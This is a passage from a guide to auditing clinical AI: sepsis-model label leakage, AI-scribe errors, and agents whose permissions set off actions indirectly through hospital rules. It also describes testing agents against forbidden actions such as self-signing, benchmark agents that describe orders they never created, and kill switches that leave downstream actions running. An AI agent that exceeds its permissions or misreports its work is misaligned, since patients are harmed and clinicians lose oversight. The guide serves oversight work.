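Late charting, as when a nurse enters a temperature an hour after taking it, is probably the most familiar fault. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of deterioration in the pager messages that staff sent each other during 111,346 hospital stays at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For predicting deterioration in the next 12 hours, a model that used only these messages had an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.773 for Epic's deterioration index. Combining the two gave 0.797. The gain is small and the margins of error overlap, but it suggests that staff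 tell each other things that aren't yet in the index's inputs. The study didn't measure charting delays.

Auditors can measure how old the data were at each run of the model if the EHR stores both when a measurement was taken and when someone entered it. For each run, they subtract the time of measurement from the time of the run. Suppose an imaginary hospital wants the model to use pulse readings no more than an hour old. If 60 of 400 sampled runs used an older reading, the hospital missed its target in 15% of the sampled runs. The auditors can then check whether those runs cluster on certain wards or shifts.

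Missing values are harder to spot because software often fills the gap. It may carry forward yesterday's result, substitute a typical value or produce no score at all, and each choice has different consequences. A typical lactate value, for example, makes an untested patient look well. Epic advises that scores from the second version of its sepsis model are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. For this reason, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis at four US health systems. These patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a usable score, and the study's accuracy figures do not include them.

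A changed code can cut off an input, as when the laboratory renames its lactate test. It can also alter what the input means. If the laboratory starts to report lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, a normal result of 2 becomes 18, and a model that ignores units will treat healthy patients as critically ill. Auditors can plot the weekly median and share of missing values for every input. A sudden step on a single date usually points to a change in the feed, because the health of a whole patient population rarely changes in a day.

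Data can also end up in the wrong patient's record. A bedside monitor may keep sending readings to the record of a patient who has just left the bed, or a doctor with two charts open may write a note in the wrong one. Staff often notice and correct the mistake, but the model may already have run on the wrong data. Auditors should list the entries that staff later marked as errors and search the inference log for runs that used them. They should also check how each feed identifies patients. Arvelo and colleagues matched pager messages without a record number by name, room and time, which is reasonable for research but risky in a live feed when patients change beds.

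### Inputs that contain the clinician's judgement

Some inputs are accurate and on time but reflect what a clinician already thinks. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test and an antibiotic. If the sepsis score uses the antibiotic order as an input, the score rises because of the doctor's suspicion, and the doctor then gets an alert about a condition they already suspect. This problem, which researchers call label leakage, can make a model look very accurate on historical data, because the orders usually come before the formal diagnosis.

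The best-documented case is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 with antibiotics among its inputs. A University of Michigan evaluation published in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Alerts fired in 18% of stays, yet the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic's own figures were higher, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

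In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on clinicians' suspicions. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier.

| Scores included | AUROC | Patients with sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
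|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on the last measure. In 84.8% of stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so a doctor can already suspect sepsis by the time a score comes, even if the patient has not yet met the criteria.

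Label leakage explains only part of the fall, since any model has less data to work with early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so a good part of the Epic model's drop probably reflects the difficulty of predicting sepsis from early data. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. An alert can help by speeding up treatment that a doctor has only begun to consider, but such a benefit would not show that the model recognised sepsis first.

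These results come from an older model. In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the range was 0.80 to 0.90. Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. It still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

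The new evaluation's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it could not count patients whose sepsis no clinician suspected. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Auditors should check which version their hospital runs before quoting these figures.

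A hospital can run the same test on its own system:

1. For each patient with sepsis, find the first order that suggests a clinician suspected it, and use its time as the cut-off.
2. Keep only the scores from before the cut-off. If the log has no scores, rerun the model with the data that had reached it by then, leaving out later corrections.
3. Choose comparable cut-offs for patients without sepsis. If their whole stay counts, they have longer to reach a high score by chance, and the model will look worse than it is.
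4. Recalculate the AUROC and the share of patients flagged, and compare them with the results for all scores before the patient met the criteria.

Suppose the imaginary hospital's alert fires for 70 of 100 patients with sepsis before they meet the criteria, but for only 31 before the first order. For the other 39, a clinician had already begun to act when it fired. The 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward might be one of them. Her score reached 64 at 02:30, after the laboratory filed a raised lactate. If a doctor ordered that test at 01:50 because she looked unwell, only scores up to 01:45 count, and the alert came too late to be the first warning. But if the ward tests lactate routinely after bowel surgery, the order isn't a sign that anyone suspected sepsis, and the alert may have been the first warning. The auditors need to read a sample of charts to tell these cases apart.

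Formal sepsis criteria are a poor guide to when an alert would be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. An alert two hours before the patient met that definition would have come five hours after they wanted to treat.

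### AI-written notes as input

Notes that one AI system writes can become another's input. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites one practice group that produced more than 2.5 million notes with AI scribes within a year.

Many drafts contain errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and examined the 565 resulting notes. AI reviewers, told to reject any doubtful finding, confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote up patients' accounts in telephone consultations as physical examinations, which nobody could have carried out by phone. The products had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented them from inventing identities and dates. Excluding those errors, the rate was 24.8%. In a sample of the notes,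 the share with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewer was. These were unedited drafts, and clinicians might have corrected some of the errors before signing.

An invented examination is hard for the next reader to detect because it looks like any other finding. A mistake about who was speaking is no easier to detect. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how a scribe can record a relative's illness as the patient's own. If the note attributes the mother's blood clot in the lung to the patient, an agent that later summarises the chart cannot detect the error from the note alone.

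Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens at this second step. They had a language model add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to a passage in each of 300 real hospital records that predate AI notes. Another model then wrote a summary of each hospital stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was a common companion of the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

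The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as possible, and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. This is less alarming than presenting a guess as fact, but a possible blood clot can still lead to a scan. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

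In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries into the records. When these made up half of the text, the final summary's accuracy was rated 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied human text. Text that an AI had only reworded caused no such drop, so the drop came from what the summaries contained. The effect was modest, and the researchers had created all the AI text themselves, so the size of the problem in today's records is unknown. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns of a slower risk, that new models trained on such records may learn to treat the absence of disease as normal.

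Auditors can trace statements back to their origin. At the imaginary hospital, they might take 200 diagnoses from the agent's drafts and find the earliest entry for each. If 30 first appeared in an AI-written note, the auditors would look for a test result, an examination or a clinician's own entry that supports each one. The AIAST label helps where a product applies it; elsewhere, the auditors must identify AI text from the drafting tool's logs. A clinician's signature on the note is weak support because it does not show that anyone checked that particular diagnosis. Repeating a diagnosis in six notes adds no support if all six mentions come from the same draft.

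## What actions the system can trigger

An unsupported diagnosis in a draft note does no harm until a person or another program acts on it. Some AI systems can only show staff a number, while others can message a patient or renew a prescription. Auditors therefore list every action a system can trigger, directly or through other software, and find out who could stop each one.

### A scale of actions

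Seven kinds of action cover most clinical AI systems. The table orders them by how much they leave to staff, with examples from the imaginary hospital. The hospital is considering the last example but has not adopted it.

| Action | Example | Who approves it | How long it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | A sepsis score in the ward's patient list | Nobody | Until someone reads it |
| Interrupt | A banner that the nurse must close before using the chart | Nobody | Not at all |
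| Notify a person | A message to the nurse's phone | Nobody | Until the nurse reads it |
| Draft text | A progress note | The doctor who signs it | Until signature; after that, only by a visible correction |
| Pend an order | Potassium tablets | The doctor who signs it | Until the patient takes the first dose |
| Act under a standing protocol | A suspicious head CT moves to the top of the worklist | The radiology department, once, for all patients | Until a radiologist reads the scans in the new order |
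| Act alone | The agent moves a follow-up appointment | Nobody | Until another patient takes the old slot |

Under a standing protocol, people decide in advance what the software should do and when, and the software applies their decision. A system that acts alone also determines whether the circumstances call for the action. Auditors should classify each action themselves, because staff may misclassify it. For example, the imaging triage tool reorders the worklist without waiting for anyone's approval, though staff may think of it as only giving advice.

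The scale measures how much control staff have, not how dangerous an action is. A wrong potassium order can stop a patient's heart even if a doctor signed it, whereas a wrongly moved appointment may cause only a wasted journey.

Besides the approver and the time limit for undoing an action, auditors record whose name appears on the action and how often the agent may take it. The name matters because an order that the agent prepares under a doctor's login looks like the doctor's own work. The rate matters because an agent can repeat a mistake many times before staff notice. If it can take an action *r* times an hour and staff need *t* hours to notice a fault, up to *r* × *t* actions can go wrong. For example, an agent that develops a fault at 22:00 can send 400 wrong messages before the day staff arrive at 08:00 if its limit is 40 an hour, but only 50 if its limit is five an hour.

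### Indirect triggering

Suppose the imaginary hospital lets its agent add diagnoses to the problem list, the part of the record that holds a patient's current conditions. The agent finds a high blood sugar reading in a patient who is taking steroids, which can raise blood sugar temporarily, and adds type 2 diabetes. A hospital rule that predates the agent enrols every patient with that diagnosis in a diabetes registry. The registry then sends the patient a phone message inviting her for an eye examination. She learns from this message that she has been diagnosed with diabetes, although the diagnosis may be wrong and no member of staff has looked at it.

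The agent's settings do not mention contacting patients. Its permission to write a diagnosis is nevertheless permission to contact them.

To find every action the agent can trigger, auditors write each rule as an arrow from an event to the action that follows. At this hospital, they find five important rules.

| Event | Action that follows | Does a person have to act first? |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis added | Enrolment in the registry | No |
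| Enrolment in the registry | Message to the patient | No |
| Enrolment in the registry | Order for a blood test, under a standing protocol | No |
| Order for a blood test | Appointment for the test | No |
| Note signed | Letter to the family doctor | Yes, a doctor signs the note |

The auditors start with *R*₀, the set of actions the agent may take directly. In each round they add every action that a rule starts from something already in the set:

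*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ {*b* : a rule leads from some action in *R*ₙ to *b*}

They stop when a round adds no new actions. The process always ends, even if the rules form a loop, because the number of actions is finite and each action enters the set only once. The final set contains all the reachable actions.

Here *R*₀ contains three actions: adding a diagnosis, drafting a note and pending an order. The first round adds enrolment in the registry, the second adds the message and the blood test order, and the third adds the appointment. The fourth round adds nothing, so the agent can reach seven actions, including four that nobody knowingly gave it.

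The letter to the family doctor is missing from this set because the agent cannot sign a note. The auditors then repeat the calculation, assuming that doctors sign whatever the agent prepares. This adds the signed note, the signed order and the letter, for a total of ten. For those three, the hospital relies entirely on the doctor's signature, which protects patients only if doctors check what they sign.

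Many rules have conditions; for example, the registry may message only patients who have had no eye examination in the past year. Auditors should treat such a condition as met, since some patients will meet it. If a rule starts only after two actions have happened, they add its result once both actions are in the set. The calculation may therefore include actions that rarely happen, but it will miss any action that depends on an unlisted rule.

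Indirect triggering also shortens the time available to undo a mistake. A doctor can delete a diagnosis at any time, but the patient may remain in the registry, and nobody can recall a message the patient has read. If the registry sends its messages at 08:00, staff have 15 hours to catch a wrong diagnosis that the agent added at 17:00. In general, the time limit for undoing an action is the time until its first irreversible consequence. The hospital can extend this limit by changing the registry rule to ignore the agent's diagnoses until a clinician confirms them. This works only if the record shows which diagnoses came from the agent.

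### Testing the actions

The auditors next compare the actions the system can trigger, the actions the hospital intended it to trigger, and the actions recorded in the logs. Each kind of mismatch requires a different response.

- If the system can reach an action that nobody intended, the hospital should withdraw a permission or change a rule, even if the action has never happened.
- If the logs contain an unintended action, the hospital should find the affected patients.
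- If an intended action never appears in the logs, either the feature is broken or staff don't use it.
- If the logs contain an action that the calculation did not predict, the list of rules is incomplete.

Test patients can expose missing rules. In a copy of the EHR, the auditors have the agent take each permitted action on a fictitious patient and note everything that changes in the record afterwards. They should wait at least a day because some rules run only at night. They should also ask the agent to do things that ought to fail, such as signing its own order, writing in the chart of a patient other than the one on the screen, or pending 50 orders in a minute. An agent may refuse once and comply the next time, so they should make each request several times.

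If the auditors test a copy of the system that can send real messages, they must redirect those messages to a test inbox before they start. A copy that can't send real messages leaves the last step, delivery to the patient, untested.

The last test is to stop the system. Suppose the auditors switch off the agent in the test copy at 14:00. It makes no further entries, and the control panel shows it as off. At 02:00 the nightly job enrols nine test patients whose diagnoses the agent had added that morning, and at 08:00 the registry messages all nine. Because the off switch doesn't stop the registry, staff in a real incident would also have to pause its messages, so the hospital needs a written list of the rules to pause along with the agent. The auditors should also check what happens to unsigned orders the agent left behind, and whether a backlog of actions runs when someone switches the agent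 back on.

### What vendors' products do

Most public descriptions of current products come from the companies that sell them or the hospitals that buy them, and they often omit who approves an action. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026) reports on Epic's announcements at a trade conference in March 2026, including Agent Factory, a product then still in preparation. It would let hospitals build their own agents, equip them with local policies and put them into use on their own schedule. Two hospitals with the same product could therefore give their agents quite different permissions, so an audit at one would not show what the agents at the other can do.

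At the conference, Epic described tools at several points on the scale. Its clinical assistant, Art, drafts the discharge summary's account of a hospital stay. Its patient assistant, Emmie, had rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments at Ochsner Health, and Epic's claim that this saved almost 750 hours of staff time suggests that staff did not approve each change. At The Christ Hospital, Art finds incidental abnormalities in radiology reports and "drives follow-up", which could mean that it notifies a doctor, prepares an order for another scan for a doctor to sign, or writes to the patient. Each would need different safeguards.

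Oracle, another large EHR company, says on an undated product page that its agents draft notes and orders and let patients book appointments. It says it plans for them to track referrals and discharges and draft requests for insurers' approval. Oracle does not specify who signs the drafted orders, so a hospital should find this out by testing.

HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (July 2026) describes agents in use at two health systems. ECU Health uses one agent to summarise charts for nurses who arrange transfers and another for discharge planning. It says the first saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations, but the account does not include how staff checked for them. Advocate Health has an agent that summarises charts for pharmacists verifying medication orders. It also has agents that handle parts of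 infusion scheduling and send patients messages through the MyChart portal. The scheduling and messaging agents are further along the scale than the ones that summarise charts. An auditor at Advocate Health would first need to know whether a member of staff approves each message.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by giving an AI system legal authority to renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval for each patient. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets the telehealth company Doctronic use its software to send renewal authorisations directly to a pharmacist. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks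 about the patient's condition, side effects and other medicines. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the software passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not start or change a treatment.

The agreement also protects clinicians from state discipline if their only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. The named prescriber can therefore be someone who made no decision about the prescription.

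In practice, doctors have kept control for longer than early reports suggested. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software would handle that class alone. About three months after launch, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written after the state published five months of results in May, also describes a first phase with doctors still involved. During those months, the software did the equivalent of pending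 an order, although it had legal authority to act alone.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

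Out of 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, of which a doctor would have held back about 65. If the software had acted alone, those 65 prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. The doctors didn't find that all 65 were dangerous, and the results don't show that the other 655 were safe. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected, so they could easily have missed a problem that its questions didn't cover. In May the state considered this gap in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examines whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample is small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

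The agreement requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests were accepted and denied, and how often doctors agreed. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who reacts badly to a drug and goes to an emergency department may never tell the company, so an auditor would want to follow up with a random sample of patients.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, arguing that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, which answers the concern about the first phase but not about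 the later ones, when the review would end. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Utah has since widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four pilots in October, by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Doctronic's 12-month agreement was due to expire later that month unless the state extended it.

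### How well agents act in a test record

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work than prescription renewal, which follows a fixed routine. They adapted 100 tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. For each task, the agent worked on a separate FHIR server that held one patient's record, based on real data with details altered for privacy. It had 14 tools for searching the record, creating orders and referrals, booking appointments, sending messages and writing files. A task took 27 tool calls on average.

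The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. To check an order, a script searched the server for one with the right drug and dose. Another language model often graded reasoning and written notes. A task counted as complete only if the agent passed every checkpoint.

The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt but only 28% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18%. This gap matters for auditors because an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next day. The newest of these models came out in April 2026, and later ones may do better.

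About half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, and 19% involved actions. In a closer comparison of the two leading models, the main action failure was an order that the agent described in its note but never created. On a ward, this could be worse than an obvious error, because the next doctor may read that the patient is receiving potassium, for example, and not order it. Auditors can look for these missing orders by comparing signed notes with the order history. If 200 notes mention 340 new orders and the history contains 318 of them, auditors have 22 to investigate.

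Even a perfect score would not show that an agent acts safely in a live record. Each test server held one patient, and the researchers deleted the server after the task. Orders did not reach a pharmacy or trigger hospital rules, so the test could not reveal indirect effects such as the registry message. Nobody else was changing the record, whereas on a ward a new potassium result may arrive between the agent's search and its order. The scripts also checked only for the orders a task required, so an agent that created the right order and an unnecessary one might still have passed.

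### Checking each action before it runs

A hospital can put a separate program between the agent and the EHR to check each action the agent proposes. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) describe such a design in *ClinGuard* for coordination work such as referrals and discharges. The agent can only propose an action, and the program then checks, in order, whether the agent has permission, whether each claim points to a source in the record, whether hospital policy allows the action, whether the proposal is complete, and whether it names a responsible person and has any signature it needs. The program approves the action, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person. The checks use mostly fixed rules, so the same proposal should get the same answer each time.

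When problems accumulate, ClinGuard can also reduce the agent's permissions from acting alone on low-risk administrative tasks, to acting with human approval, to silent mode. It has not yet run in live care. The researchers have proposed a trial at Duke, and three of them are named on a patent application for the system.

The researchers tested ClinGuard by planting faults in proposals to move patients to nursing facilities. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real, de-identified records. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check flagged the faulty version and not the original. The researchers derived the faults, such as a reference to a policy that doesn't exist, from ClinGuard's own rules. The test therefore shows that the checks work as designed, but not how many of an agent's natural mistakes they would catch.

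The checks took about a tenth of a second of the 24 to 28 seconds spent on each proposal. The full delay would be longer, because ClinGuard sent 656 of 674 proposals back for revision and ultimately approved none, so every one would have had to wait for a person. This was partly because the test data lacked some documents. Only about a fifth of the proposals had broken a rule serious enough for an outright block. Because ClinGuard approved nothing, the test cannot show how often it would block a correct action in a hospital with complete records.

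That rate largely determines whether such a check is worth having. Suppose the imaginary hospital's agent proposes 1,000 orders, 20 of them faulty, and a check catches 90% of the faulty orders but wrongly blocks 5% of the correct ones. The check then blocks 18 faulty orders and 49 correct ones. If a pharmacist needs four minutes to review each blocked order, the 67 reviews take about four and a half hours.

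The check does more good than harm if a faulty order is more than about 2.7 times (49/18) as harmful as a delay to a correct one. That is probably true for potassium tablets. For the first antibiotic in sepsis, a delay may be as dangerous as many of the errors the check would catch, so the hospital might let those orders go straight to a doctor for signature. The hospital also needs a manual route for every kind of order, because ClinGuard authorises nothing when it cannot reach its own rules or write to its log.

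A check of this kind examines only the actions the agent proposes. It could approve the diabetes diagnosis because the entry is permitted and has a source in the record, and the registry would still message the patient. To prevent that, the hospital has to write the actions an entry can trigger into the check's rules, so that a diagnosis that leads to a message needs the same approval as the message.

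## How long it takes for an alert to lead to treatment

After a sepsis alert is sent, the patient waits while staff read it, come to the bedside, order an antibiotic and give it. Auditors split this wait into intervals, each with a recorded start and end, to find out how long each step takes.

### One alert, from measurement to first dose

At the imaginary hospital, a nurse on a medical ward takes a 66-year-old man's temperature and pulse at 02:00. He receives his first dose of antibiotic at 04:45, 165 minutes later.

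| Step | Time | Minutes since the step before | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse measures temperature and pulse | 02:00 | – | EHR, time of measurement |
| Nurse enters them in the chart | 02:25 | 25 | EHR, time of entry |
| Model gives a score of 66 and the alert fires | 02:30 | 5 | Inference log |
| Paging server sends the message | 02:31 | 1 | Paging log |
| Nurse opens the message | 03:10 | 39 | Paging log |
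| Nurse examines the patient | 03:40 | 30 | Nursing note |
| Doctor orders an antibiotic | 03:55 | 15 | Order history |
| Nurse gives the first dose | 04:45 | 50 | Medication record |

The software accounts for at most six of the 165 minutes, those between 02:25 and 02:31, so a faster model would have saved this man almost no time. The longest waits were for the drug to arrive and for somebody to open the message. The 25 minutes before the nurse entered the readings also matter, but an audit that started from the alert log would miss them.

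Computers stamped 02:25, 02:30 and 02:31 automatically, so those times are reliable once auditors have corrected for clock errors. The nurse typed 02:00 herself and may have rounded it. In some EHRs, the time of measurement defaults to the time of entry, which hides any charting delay. Auditors can check for rounding by counting how many measurements fall exactly on the hour or half-hour. If half of them do, people are rounding.

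The examination time is the least reliable, because no device records it. The recorded time, 03:40, comes from a note the nurse wrote at 04:10. Other entries, such as a new blood pressure reading at 03:44, can help narrow down when the examination happened. The 03:10 timestamp does not prove that anyone read the message. The nurse scanned the drug's barcode at 04:45, but the drip may have started a few minutes later.

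### Choosing where the clock starts and stops

Response time is the time from when an alert fires to a human action, and the hospital has to specify which action. For this man, staff opened the message after 40 minutes, examined him after 70, placed the order after 85 and gave the first dose after 135. A report should therefore state which action it uses to measure response time.

Published studies also measure time to treatment from different starting points. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of standard treatment pathways for sepsis, found that patients received antibiotics 43 minutes sooner on average after emergency departments introduced a pathway. Most of its studies measured from triage, the first assessment on arrival, but several measured from when the patient met the criteria for sepsis or a clinician recognised it. These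 differences affect the change within each hospital less than they affect comparisons of absolute times between hospitals.

It also helps to divide the wait at the doctor's order. *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, a study of emergency patients with suspected sepsis, defines recognition delay as the time from arrival to the order, and treatment delay as the time from the order to the start of treatment. If the clock starts at 02:00 for the man on the ward, his recognition delay was 115 minutes and his treatment delay was 50. A message to a nurse can shorten the recognition delay but does little to shorten the treatment delay, which depends on the pharmacy and on whether the ward stocks the drug.

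### Summarising many response times

Suppose the hospital's staff open 70 of 100 alerts. If a report includes only the opened alerts, the median is roughly the time of the 35th fastest, say 20 minutes. If it includes all 100 and counts the unopened alerts as slower than the opened ones, the median is roughly the time of the 50th fastest, which might be 45 minutes. The median for opened alerts is also misleading because it falls if nurses stop opening the alerts that usually take them longest.

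Unanswered alerts therefore have to stay in the count. The simplest measure that includes them is the share of all alerts that staff open within a set time, such as 15 minutes. If staff open fewer than half of the alerts, the median time to opening can't be calculated, and the hospital should report this share instead.

A time-to-event curve gives a fuller picture. It shows, for each minute after the alert, what share of alerts is still waiting for an answer. The difficulty is that some waits end without one, for instance because the patient moves to another hospital and the alert lapses. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, divides the time into steps and multiplies together the share left waiting at each step:

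*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), for all steps *i* up to time *t*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of alerts still waiting at the start of step *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the number that staff open during it. Suppose staff open 30 of 100 alerts in the first 15 minutes. Ten of the remaining 70 patients then leave for another hospital, and staff open 15 of the other 60 alerts in the next 15 minutes. The share still waiting after 30 minutes is 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so staff opened an estimated 47.5%. The estimate would be 50% if we left out the ten transferred patients and 45% if we counted their alerts as ignored.

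The method assumes that staff would have answered the lapsed alerts about as fast as the rest. This is reasonable when an alert lapsed because of a planned transfer, but wrong when the patient died or went to intensive care before anyone answered it. Auditors should report those deaths and intensive care transfers as separate outcomes and read the patients' charts.

Time to examination makes sense for all alerts, including false ones, but time to antibiotic makes sense only for patients who had sepsis. Patients who had sepsis but never received an antibiotic belong in the count too.

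The median also obscures delays for the patients at greatest risk, who are often those who wait longest. Auditors should report the time by which staff had answered 90% of alerts, because the slowest tenth waited longer than that. At the imaginary hospital, staff might take 35 minutes to open 90% of daytime alerts and 140 minutes to open 90% of those at night, even though the median times are 8 and 11 minutes.

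Auditors should make the same split by ward and by patient group, such as patients who need an interpreter or surgical patients on a medical ward. Small groups give unstable results. With 20 alerts in a group, the slowest tenth is two patients, and reading both charts is more useful than comparing percentages.

Auditors should add up the intervals for each patient or add up the mean intervals. The medians of the seven intervals generally do not add up to the median total delay, because the patients whose readings reach the chart late are often not the ones whose drug is delayed.

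### Lead time

A quick response helps only if the alert came early enough. Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it is meant to predict. If a ward takes 70 minutes to examine a patient after an alert, a lead time of one hour is too short for staff to act before the event.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven Yale New Haven hospitals. In 16,693 of these (4.6%), the patient deteriorated, which meant dying on a ward or going straight from a ward to intensive care. Three scores use AI: eCART, the Rothman Index and Epic's deterioration index. The other three, NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS, add up points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can calculate them by hand. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each score's high-risk threshold to give about the same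 rate of false alarms per reading.

| Score | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorations flagged beforehand | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (AI) | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| MEWS | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |
| Epic's index (AI) | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index (AI) | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |

The researchers gave every missed deterioration a lead time of zero, for the same reason that a response-time figure should include unanswered alerts. This rule largely explains the results at the bottom of the table. The Rothman Index flagged fewer than half of the deteriorations, so its median was zero. Epic's index missed 46.3%, so its median was among the shortest warnings it gave. It gave at least 39 hours' warning for a quarter of all deteriorations, or nearly half of those it flagged. At this threshold,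 it missed deteriorations more often than it warned of them late.

Lead time also depends on the threshold. At a lower, moderate-risk threshold, Epic's index and NEWS both had a median lead time of 31 hours, but each flagged about a third of all admissions. A hospital can get earlier warnings by lowering the threshold, but its staff will receive more alerts and may respond to them more slowly.

Long lead times can also make a score look better than it is. The study measured lead time from the first alert of the stay, so a patient who crossed the threshold on Monday, recovered, and collapsed on Thursday from another cause counts as three days of warning. At four of the hospitals, rapid-response nurses received alerts on their phones during the study, which may have hastened some transfers to intensive care and prevented others. The paper's listed affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART.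 Commercial interest is less likely to explain the good result for NEWS, because nobody on the team was selling it.

Nobody knows the ideal lead time. Edelson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting criteria for deterioration, so an auditor could start by counting the deteriorations for which lead time exceeded the ward's usual response time by several hours.

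### TREWS and the value of a prompt answer

The fullest published record of how clinicians respond to an AI alert comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals starting in 2018. The alert appears as an icon in the patient list and does not interrupt clinicians. A clinician who clicks the icon sees the reasons for the alert and enters whether the patient has sepsis. The model does not use antibiotics as an input.

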